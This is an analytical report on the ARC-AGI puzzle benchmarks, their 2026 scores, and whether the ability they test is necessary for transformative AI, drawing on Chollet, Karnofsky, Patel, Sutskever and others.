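# Is abstract puzzle-solving necessary for transformative AI?

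## The puzzles, today's scores, and what "transformative" means

Some tests of artificial intelligence (AI) use abstract puzzles, in which the test-taker must work out an unfamiliar rule from very few examples. The best known are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and which the ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs. Their designers meant them to be easy for people and hard for AI, and for about five years the strongest models failed them. Some researchers concluded from those failures that an AI cannot transform the economy or science if it cannot solve abstract puzzles, or if it lacks the ability they test. This report calls that the necessity claim. Leading models now solve most of the puzzles, but the claim still matters for forecasting. People who accept it have reason to think that a barrier to very large effects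 has fallen, while people who reject it should doubt that either the old failures or any failures on the next test, ARC-AGI-4, reveal much about AI's effect on the economy. The foundation hopes to release that test in early 2027, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

### The grid puzzles

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), share a format. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair an input and its output, followed by a new input without its output. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker infers the rule that turns each input into its output and applies it to the new input.

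The following task is invented but follows the format. In the first pair, the input is a black grid with a red block of four cells in the upper left corner, a blue block of two cells lower down, and a single green cell near the right edge. The output is the same grid with all three blocks in red. The rule could be that every block turns red, takes the colour of the topmost block, or takes the colour of the largest. In the second pair, the input has a yellow block of two cells at the top, a single red cell in the middle, and a blue block of five cells in the lower right corner, and all three are blue in the output. This rules out the first two possibilities and leaves the third, that every block takes the colour of the largest. The new input has a red block of three cells, two single yellow cells, and a green block of six. The correct output is the same grid with every block in green, and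 the test-taker has to draw it cell by cell rather than pick it from a list.

Solving this puzzle requires a sense that neighbouring cells of one colour form an object and that objects have sizes, but no vocabulary, facts or school mathematics. The designers call such assumptions "Core Knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for the basic grasp of objects, space and purposeful movement that people have from very early in life. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation paper that introduced the third version of the test, gives two further reasons for the format. Every task is unique, so a system cannot succeed by remembering old answers, and each task has too few examples for a system to learn much from them alone by statistical methods.

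ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but uses more complex rules. A task may require several steps in order, or may contain a symbol whose meaning the solver has to learn from the examples. A harder version of the invented task might recolour the blocks as before, then slide each one towards the edge of the grid that a small marker points to. The solver would have to work out what the marker means from the examples alone. The foundation estimates that an average task takes a person about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2.

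### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet published the first puzzles alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), and their design follows from the paper's central distinction between skill and intelligence. Skill is how well a system performs a given task. Chollet argued that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because developers can improve performance at almost any fixed task with enough hand-written knowledge or training examples. They did this for chess and Go, and the resulting system may be useless at everything else. He proposed measuring intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how efficiently a system gains new skills across a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks depart from that experience.

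On this view, two systems with the same test score can differ enormously in intelligence if one needed ten examples to reach it and the other needed ten million. The grid puzzles assume little starting knowledge and supply little experience, so Chollet hoped that differences in score would mostly reflect efficiency.

A puzzle score still measures skill, so a developer can try to raise it through training too. The foundation believes this has happened with both grid versions, whether by accident or on purpose. A developer can have a model invent and solve tasks in the same style, keep the solutions that a program confirms as correct, and train on the reasoning that led to them. This loop can run to millions of tasks. The foundation cites as evidence its own test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI data represent colours as numbers, and the model used the right colour names in its reasoning,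 although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor which colour each number represents. The model had evidently met a good deal of ARC-AGI material in training, but the colour names don't show how much that familiarity raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the still grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo key and, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. At launch, AI models were essentially told only that they were playing a game and should try to win, and how to format a reply.

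ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 account of how the model played, describes two of the games. In the first, the player finds a way through a maze-like space, past guards and moving patrols. In the second, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms by clicking the right spots. A newcomer to either game has to press something, see what changes, then guess a rule and test it, while also working out the aim. ARC Prize divides this work into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning; only modelling carries over from the grid puzzles.

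Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To keep players from winning by luck, the foundation ran random play for a million steps and required that it beat no level after the first. The foundation made 25 games public and kept 110 in two private sets.

The score is called relative human action efficiency, and it depends on how many moves a player needs as well as on whether the player wins. Ten members of the public try each game. For every level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of moves and takes a performer at or just above the middle, for instance the third-best of five, as the human baseline. The AI agent's score for the level is then the baseline divided by the agent's own number of moves, squared:

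level score = (human moves ÷ agent moves)²

In the foundation's example, the baseline human finishes a level in 10 moves and an agent takes 100. The ratio is 0.1, which is squared to give the agent a score of 1% for the level. An agent that took 20 moves would earn 25%. Without the squaring it would earn 50%, which the designers thought too generous for an agent that needed twice as many moves as the human.

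A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting more. In a game of five levels, the first counts for 1/15, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. An agent that clears only the first three can get at most 6/15, or 40%, however few moves it uses. If it needed twice the human number of moves on each of the three, it would score 10%. Credit for beating the human baseline is capped so that one lucky shortcut cannot inflate the result. The paper's text puts the cap at 115% for a level, but the formula applies the limit before squaring, which gives about 132%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

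An agent can score 10% by finishing many levels inefficiently, so the score is not the share of games it won. To save money, the foundation also stops an agent after five times the human median number of moves. The agent in the example would therefore be stopped at around move 50, before finishing the level, and would score zero.

The score counts only moves, so a model may reason at any length between them without penalty. One run by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, cost about $19,000 on the semi-private set of 55 games, or roughly $340 a game if the model played each of them once. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. An "efficient" system in ARC-AGI-3 is therefore one that needs little experience of the game, even if it uses a great deal of money and computing power.

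### Scores in December 2026

Little room for improvement remains on the grid puzzles. The ARC Prize foundation runs a yearly competition in which outside teams submit programs that must work offline, without calling a commercial model. A year ago it announced a winning score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In the results of 4 December 2026, the top entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85%, the organisers' main goal. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

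Commercial models do slightly better, although they are tested on a different hidden set of tasks. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, with both at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Very small models can also do surprisingly well. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Leading language models are thousands of times larger, and a model that small is unlikely to be useful for much besides the puzzles.

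Leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly full marks in about six months. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the foundation tested four leading models, and the best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra came close to full marks at the start of September.

Scores depend on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize now reports scores under two conditions. The standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every model, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Scores are much higher with the provider adapter, which uses the developer's own features to preserve a model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next.

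| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra and the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 come from ARC Prize. The foundation doesn't name the harness used for the 97.7%, but the score fits the pattern of the adapter results. The other figures come from Faisal's account of the December announcement. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the first column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the second, so which model is best at these games depends on the column used.

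With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the test's designers, who had expected before launch that the number of moves would keep separating people from machines, because an AI that won would probably need far more trial and error. ARC Prize now describes a pattern closer to all or nothing, in which a leading model generally needs about as many moves as a person once it has grasped how a game works.

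The foundation nonetheless declines to call GPT-6 Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. It said at launch that a full score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the world. It also expects a future AGI to solve the games under the standard harness, where the best score in December was just over 80%.

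### Transformative AI and AGI

The usual sense of "transformative AI" comes from a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. The definition concerns AI's effects, and Karnofsky stated explicitly that a system could meet it while lacking many of the abilities that people have.

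He also described three more specific ways to qualify. An AI could, without help, do everything human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that accounted for more than half of the world's wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself. The first plausibly requires an ability to handle unfamiliar problems, since research consists largely of them. The third may require very little of that ability, because a surveillance system could reshape politics by doing one familiar task on an enormous scale.

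In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone observed that people used the term for changes of very different sizes, and they separated three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI causes practically irreversible change in one area, such as warfare. "Transformative" AI causes such change across most important aspects of life and society. "Radically transformative" AI causes change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This top level corresponds to what Karnofsky meant by "transformative", and this report uses the word in his sense from here on. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone agreed with Karnofsky that AI might have very large effects on society without reaching human-level cognition. They favored the term partly because talk of "human-level AI" tends to hide that possibility.

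Definitions of AGI instead describe what the system can do. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition takes Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, sets the threshold at the human level, and includes no economic criterion. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is a standard of performance, regardless of how the system acquired its skills. A model trained at great expense on every common occupation could meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

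The two standards also require different evidence. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it highlighted the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but gave no result on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, as EconoTimes noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The puzzle score is directly relevant to ARC Prize's definition, but it is relevant to OpenAI's only if models that do well at unfamiliar games also tend to do well at paid work.

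These differences change what the necessity claim means. If "transformative" meant "AGI in ARC Prize's sense", the claim would be true almost by definition, because people can learn to solve these puzzles and such a system could learn whatever people can. It would also imply nothing about growth, jobs or scientific progress. Under Karnofsky's definition, the claim is about causes and could be false. Many specialised systems might together do enough work to transform an economy, even if none of them could learn an unfamiliar game. An AGI in ARC Prize's sense might also fail to be transformative because it cost so much to run that hardly anyone used it.

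## Four different claims of necessity

People who say abstract puzzle-solving is necessary for transformative AI mean different things. Some mean that an AI needs a good score on the puzzles. Others mean that it needs the ability behind the score, fluid reasoning, which is working out something new without relying on learned knowledge or practised skill. They also differ over whether the AI itself needs this ability or the people working with it could supply it. Still others think that AI could do without the ability but will acquire it anyway.

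| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Score claim | A transformative AI must score well on abstract puzzles. | One transformative AI with a low score |
| Ability claim | A transformative AI must itself have the ability that the designers meant the puzzles to test, whatever its score. | One transformative AI that lacks the ability |
| Whole-system claim | The ability must be present somewhere in the whole arrangement of models, tools and people. | A transformation in which no part of the arrangement, human or machine, has the ability |
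| Package claim | Transformative AI does not require the ability, but in practice AI will acquire it along with its other abilities. | A lasting separation, in which AI has the other abilities and goes on lacking this one |

The package claim is not strictly a claim of necessity, but it belongs here because it supports a similar forecast, that transformative AI will be good at unfamiliar problems.

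If an AI transformed the economy while scoring 5% on some future set of puzzles, the score claim would be false. The ability claim could still be true, because the AI might have fluid reasoning that the test failed to detect. Refuting the ability claim would take evidence that the AI lacks fluid reasoning, such as failure on unfamiliar problems in every format, including those it otherwise handles well. The ability claim is therefore harder to refute than the score claim, but less useful to a forecaster who has only scores.

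The ability claim implies the score claim only if we also assume that any AI with fluid reasoning will do well on the puzzles. Chollet came close to asserting this in January 2025, in a post that Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Chollet wrote that failing ARC-AGI-1 signified a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations, while passing it showed some fluid intelligence but gave little indication of how much. Other people base forecasts directly on the score. In *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor listed the 3% score among the evidence against AGI arriving very soon.

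### A blind mathematician and a million tries

A blind mathematician would score zero on a test of coloured grids shown on a screen, however good she is at problems that nobody has solved before. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence in such cases. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They observe that researchers readily doubt whether a language model's success shows competence, but seldom doubt that its failure shows a lack of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that neither a single success nor a single failure settles whether a system has a capacity.

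The mathematician is therefore a counterexample to the premise that anyone with the ability will score well, but not to the ability claim, since she has the ability. A fairer test would give her the grids as raised tiles or as numbers read aloud. Language models received the puzzles as text, which raised a similar question. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people would also struggle with a grid written as a string of digits. Chollet replied that the grids were small and easy to write as text, and that models trained on some of the tasks coped well with slight variations of them. He concluded that the models failed because new tasks were unfamiliar, not because of the format. This is the right kind of reply because it tries to rule out an obstacle like the mathematician's screen, but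 it has to be made again for each model and test.

A machine might solve every puzzle, but only after a million tries. Whether that counts against it depends largely on what a try is. The machine might generate a million possible rules, check each against the solved examples, and submit an answer based on one that fits. Chollet told Patel that the approaches then working well on the puzzles were closer to this kind of search than to ordinary language models. The search uses a lot of computing power but no experience beyond the few examples that every test-taker gets. Since Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system uses experience, a million tries of this kind do not by themselves count against the machine.

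If the machine instead has to submit each answer and learn whether it was right, it uses a million pieces of experience where a person uses three or four. It lacks the ability in Chollet's sense, and it would fail any test that limits attempts. It might still be valuable where failed attempts do little harm and cost little, as when a computer can check a program automatically, but bridge builders can't learn through a million failures. The ability claim would be false if the fields that can tolerate so many failures were large enough to transform the economy by themselves.

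### An economy run from a store of procedures

The ability claim faces a harder test in an economy run from a vast store of known procedures. For every task, from preparing a tax return to replacing a hip, machines look up the procedure and carry it out, but none can devise a new one. Philosophers have long discussed a conversational version of this case. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically although only one was intelligent. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises his best-known example, a machine that holds up its end of any conversation because its memory already contains every answer. The post came after a paper by the same author arguing that no such machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell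 a computer's conversation from a person's.

No table could list an answer for every 30 by 30 grid in ten colours, because there are 10⁹⁰⁰ such grids and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A procedure is far more compact. The rule "give every block the colour of the largest" fits in one line and covers every grid to which it applies. Millière and Rathkopf make the same contrast with addition, where a general method can solve sums that are missing from a memorised table. A store of procedures could therefore deal with endless new instances of familiar tasks, though not with a new kind of task.

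Whether this economy would count as transformed depends on which of Karnofsky's criteria one applies. His criterion for jobs covers a fixed list of tasks, those that people were paid to do in 2016, and in principle someone could write a procedure for each of them. His criterion for science is much harder to meet with stored procedures, even though some research methods, such as screening thousands of compounds, are themselves procedures. The ability claim is therefore more plausible for transformation through science than through automating existing jobs.

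Chollet accepts that stored behaviour would be enough in a sufficiently static and predictable world. He told Patel that in such a world evolution would have written the right behaviour into human genes, as it has for many insects. But he argues that the actual world keeps changing. *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, another forum post, quotes him describing current AI as an attempt to prepare for everything, which he considers impossible. The disagreement is therefore about how much novelty the world contains and who or what has to deal with it.

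The store also shows that the whole-system claim is ambiguous. Whoever wrote the procedures presumably worked out things that were new at the time. If the "whole arrangement" includes everyone who ever contributed to it, no human economy could count against the claim, because all of them rest on past discoveries. The claim can be tested only if it is about the arrangement as it now runs.

### A firm with a few people in it

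In a more familiar arrangement, machines do all of a firm's routine work and a few people deal with every new situation. If such firms spread until they had transformed the economy, the ability claim would be false, because the machines would lack fluid reasoning, but the whole-system claim would still hold, because the people would have it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest something similar, that many separate AI services, rather than one human-level intelligence, might together perform most economically relevant tasks. They add that the largest historical changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, so it would be odd to require a single model to have every important ability.

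Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the term "jagged frontier" for AI's uneven abilities, describes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical evidence. The work took two days, compared with roughly twelve work-years by the usual methods. The model could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data, so people had to do this. The case shows that a small amount of human help can let a model do much more. It is weaker evidence about fluid reasoning, because neither task required people to solve a new kind of problem.

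The whole-system claim is almost certainly true while people remain in charge of firms and laboratories, because any system that includes people includes fluid reasoning. A forecaster needs to know whether those people can supply enough of it. A thousandfold increase in routine work might produce a thousandfold increase in unfamiliar problems, and the few people in the firm would then limit its growth. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner expects that combinations of people and AI may stay important for a long time because people can fill in where AI is weak. If she is right, the ability claim could be false for years before anyone learned whether machines could do without people.

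### Useful and transformative

Only a transformative AI that scores badly would refute the score claim. People often argue that AI does not need to solve abstract puzzles because companies paid for models that scored a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Those purchases show only that a model can score badly and still be useful.

The gap between the two is very large. Karnofsky introduced his definition by contrasting it with changes in American policy worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which he treated as smaller in scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put electricity and the internal combustion engine only at their middle level, so an AI as important as electricity would still fall short of "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense. Open Philanthropy later published a note to explain how extreme a change it meant and how much this differed from ordinary talk of a "fourth industrial revolution".

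Chollet's view also predicts that models can fail the puzzles and still be useful, so their earning money doesn't count against it. In another post quoted by Willison, he wrote that memorisation could be tremendously useful for automating a known task, as long as the system did not have to adapt to novelty.

Their success is still indirect evidence. The necessity claim becomes less plausible if AI spreads from one kind of work to the next while its fluid reasoning stays poor, because each new kind of work could have required better fluid reasoning but did not. The claim becomes more plausible if AI's usefulness levels off and the remaining work consists mainly of unfamiliar problems. A single profitable model is compatible with either outcome.

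### From people to machines

The opposite mistake is to infer that every highly capable system must be able to reason about unfamiliar things because every highly capable person can. People share a brain design and an evolutionary history, so abilities that always occur together in them may occur separately in something built differently. Block imagined Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds work by quite different mechanisms, and wrote that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". Millière and Rathkopf warn of a similar bias against language models, in which a critic takes any difference from the human method as proof that the model is not really competent.

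The underlying idea, which philosophers call multiple realizability, is that different physical structures can carry out the same function. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Since bees and humans both have memory, the comparison suggests only that a machine could have fluid reasoning by some non-human means. The ability claim permits that, so the example is not enough to support critics of the necessity claim.

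Multiple realizability refutes the ability claim only if the function in question is economic transformation itself and fluid reasoning is just one way of achieving it. A mousetrap, a standard example in this literature, can work with a spring, glue or a falling door, so a spring is not necessary. But every trap needs some way to keep the mouse from leaving. The general idea of multiple realizability does not settle whether fluid reasoning is like the spring or like holding the mouse.

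The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out an objection from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. If two mechanisms share the features that matter for a function, he argued, they are not really different ways of performing it. If they share few of those features, few interesting generalisations will hold for both. So the more an AI's workings differ from a human mind's, the less one can infer about it from how abilities go together in people. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from AI's failures, arguing that human intuitions about how AI performance carries over from one task to another are badly wrong. Successes can mislead too, since the tiny model that scored over 35% on ARC-AGI-2 would make a poor employee, whereas a person with that score might make a good one.

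### Uneven ability, and whether it will last

Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged" when they are far more uneven than a person's, or uneven in different places. The term comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, AI improved performance by as much as 40% on tasks within its abilities, and lowered it by an average of 19 percentage points on a task outside them. The consultants could not easily tell which kind of task they had, because the two looked similar. Because of this unevenness, a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026).

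Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure a model's jaggedness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so it is zero for a model whose result is the same on every task, whether above or below the human average. They illustrate the method with ARC-AGI-1 and AIME, an American mathematics competition.

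| Model | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above the human average | 1.02 below | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above | 0.91 |

The older model scored near the top of a strong field in mathematics but well below the average person on the puzzles, while the newer model's performance was more even. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and the mathematics score had little room to rise, since the newer model averaged 14.25 points out of 15. But the example shows that a model can be weak at abstract puzzles and very strong elsewhere.

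Morris and colleagues think AI that is very strong in some skills could transform society long before it reached human level in all of them. They also think a model needs a minimum of general ability, such as memory or planning, before those strengths matter much. This suggests a weaker version of the ability claim, in which a transformative AI needs some fluid reasoning but may have less of it than most people.

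The package claim depends on whether the weak spots improve. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick gives a reason to expect that they will: AI companies concentrate on whatever weakness is holding their systems back, as they did with mathematics, and progress then comes in sudden jumps. Toner reports the argument that once AI can automate AI research, it can fix its own weaknesses, but she doubts that unevenness will disappear soon. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answers, but they have no comparable check for business strategy, or for work that depends on long-standing relationships and undocumented office routines. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a mathematical model that is consistent with both views. In it, more training towards a narrow goal does not necessarily make a system's abilities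 more even, but training aimed at a neglected ability can revive it.

A computer can check the answers to puzzles, so on Toner's account puzzle scores should catch up early, whether or not fluid reasoning in messier work does. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 fits the package claim, but it could also mean that companies fixed a conspicuous weakness and left the broader one in place. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to watch how new models handle unfamiliar problems that nobody has trained them for, and people who hold the package claim would have to say how many years of failure on such problems would count as a lasting separation.

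## The case that transformative AI must handle novelty

The most persuasive case for necessity begins with the work that an economy needs done, and arrives at coloured grids only in its last step. François Chollet, Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, have each argued for parts of it. Put together, the parts run as follows:

1. To transform the economy or science, AI must do most of the valuable work in it.
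2. That work keeps presenting situations that no training covered.
3. To deal with such a situation, a worker has to infer new rules from little evidence.
4. Abstract puzzles test this ability in a pure form.

It follows that an AI which fails the puzzles will not transform the economy or science.

The argument draws a conclusion only from failure, because an AI could pass the tests and still lack something else that work requires, as people sometimes do. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man stayed articulate, solved small puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he needed hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions. The near-perfect scores of late 2026 therefore don't show that AI is ready to transform anything. After OpenAI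 released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### AI must do most of the valuable work

Patel and Sutskever both picture AI taking over whole jobs. Sutskever compares a future system to a very bright, eager 15-year-old who knows little. An employer could send it to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel adds that copies of such a system could merge what they learned, which people cannot do, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thinks this might look like an intelligence explosion even if AI never sped up its own development. Sutskever thinks very rapid growth is possible but won't say how rapid, because the world is large and much of it moves slowly.

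This premise closely matches Karnofsky's criterion for jobs. It leaves out the other ways AI could qualify as transformative under his definition, such as by being a surveillance technology that does only a tiny share of the world's work.

The ARC Prize Foundation also distinguishes economic output from intelligence. On its website, it calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation writes that people around the world now expect AI agents to transform software engineering first and most other industries later, by automating a wide range of tasks. "Transform" may mean less there than in Karnofsky's definition, and the foundation credits those agents with some fluid reasoning, which it traces to OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Even so, the foundation expected very large effects from a line of systems when the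 best of them scored below 1% on its newest test.

### Work keeps presenting situations that no training covered

Patel makes a strong version of this claim in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), an essay he also read on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argues that tasks differ between people and, for the same person, from day to day, so nobody could automate even a single job by building in a fixed set of skills beforehand. As evidence, he cites AI companies paying for practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't practise every program they may one day need, and a company that expected its models to learn on the job soon would have little reason to pay for this practice. The inference is suggestive but not conclusive, since a company might expect its models to learn on the job in three years and still want to sell spreadsheet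 skills now.

Patel can be right even if much paid work is repetitive, because a job consists of many tasks. Suppose a clerk handles 50 insurance claims a day, and on average one of them is unlike anything in the company's records. If these odd claims arrive at random, only about 36% of days and less than 1% of five-day weeks will have none. A machine that can handle only routine claims could not replace this clerk. It could still do 98% of the claims, and one person could handle the odd ones from about 50 desks, provided that they took no longer than ordinary claims and the machine recognised them as odd. Novelty at this rate is therefore a serious obstacle to replacing every worker, but a much smaller obstacle to automating most of the work.

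The argument also depends on what counts as new. An invoice from an unknown supplier has new details but follows familiar rules, so a model trained on millions of invoices will probably handle it. A new tax changes the rules. Only this second kind of novelty supports the argument, so counting everything unexpected in a working day would overstate how much of it there is.

Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence is the main answer to the apparent counterexamples, models that already do skilled work well. Developers can produce skill with enough training data, so high performance on a familiar task shows how much they put into that task and little about what would happen if the task changed. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he complains that the field's focus on ever-larger models blurred this distinction. The argument for necessity requires only that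 efficiency in acquiring skills, which is how Chollet defines intelligence, be one manifestation of it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, grants this much, though it doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency.

However, if developers can buy skill, they might buy it for every task that is valuable enough. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, took roughly this position on Patel's podcast in 2025. He said that even if AI progress stalled completely, people should expect white-collar work to be automated within five years, because it is so valuable and data on it is so easy to collect. Patel disagreed in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), guessing that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear under such a stall. Progress did not stall, so neither forecast has been tested.

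Chollet's view here is closer to Bricken's than one might expect. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) predict steady automation wherever models have enough knowledge and a computer can check the results, but they say that gathering the knowledge and building the checks is expensive, specialised work. The dispute is therefore partly about how much this work costs and how fast it can be done. Developers can eventually cover a fixed list of tasks, but they will always be behind if the list changes faster than they can train models for it.

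The premise looks safer in science, because discovery requires new results, though a new result doesn't always require a new way of thinking. Chollet and colleagues accept that AI has helped to produce novel results in quantum physics, a field that training data cover well, but they doubt that it can achieve what they call paradigm-shifting innovation. In January 2026 they placed machines capable of such innovation in the realm of science fiction. By April, in *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had softened this to "well outside our reach".

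### New situations require inferring rules from little evidence

Sutskever told Patel that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He gave this as one reason why models do so well on hard tests while their economic effect lags far behind. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

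He also compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

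Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, much as training does for a model. This may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Since people learn those quickly and reliably too, he infers that they have a better method of learning than models do. He said he had opinions about what that method is but could not discuss them freely, so that part of his case is hard to assess.

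Patel's evidence is his own experience with language models. By June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools with them to clean up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they did not improve. A model would begin to pick up his style after he rewrote a paragraph for it, then lose what it had learned when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and expecting the next to play Charlie Parker from written notes. His human editors became very good because they noticed many small things for themselves.

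This describes learning over months, which is different from working out a rule in five minutes. Patel writes that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements, rather than because of their raw intelligence. His own experience suggests that he would rather employ a machine that needed weeks to grasp a rule but never lost it than one that could solve any new puzzle but retained nothing the next morning, even though the slower machine would do badly on the puzzles.

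In a comment on Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw a closer connection, writing that many people count the speed of learning on the job as one aspect of intelligence. In people, ability on tasks with quick feedback, such as IQ tests, correlates quite closely with ability on tasks with slow feedback, although AIs tend to be relatively worse when feedback is slow. If the correlation is weaker in AIs, a low puzzle score is weaker evidence about how they would learn over months.

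Greenblatt also doubted that an inability to learn on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, models of mid-2025 could not match people who had three hours, which he attributed to the models being bad agents or generally confused. Three hours is too short for months of accumulated context to matter much. His objection therefore weakens Patel's version of the argument but may help Chollet's, because confusion within a few hours looks more like poor reasoning than poor memory.

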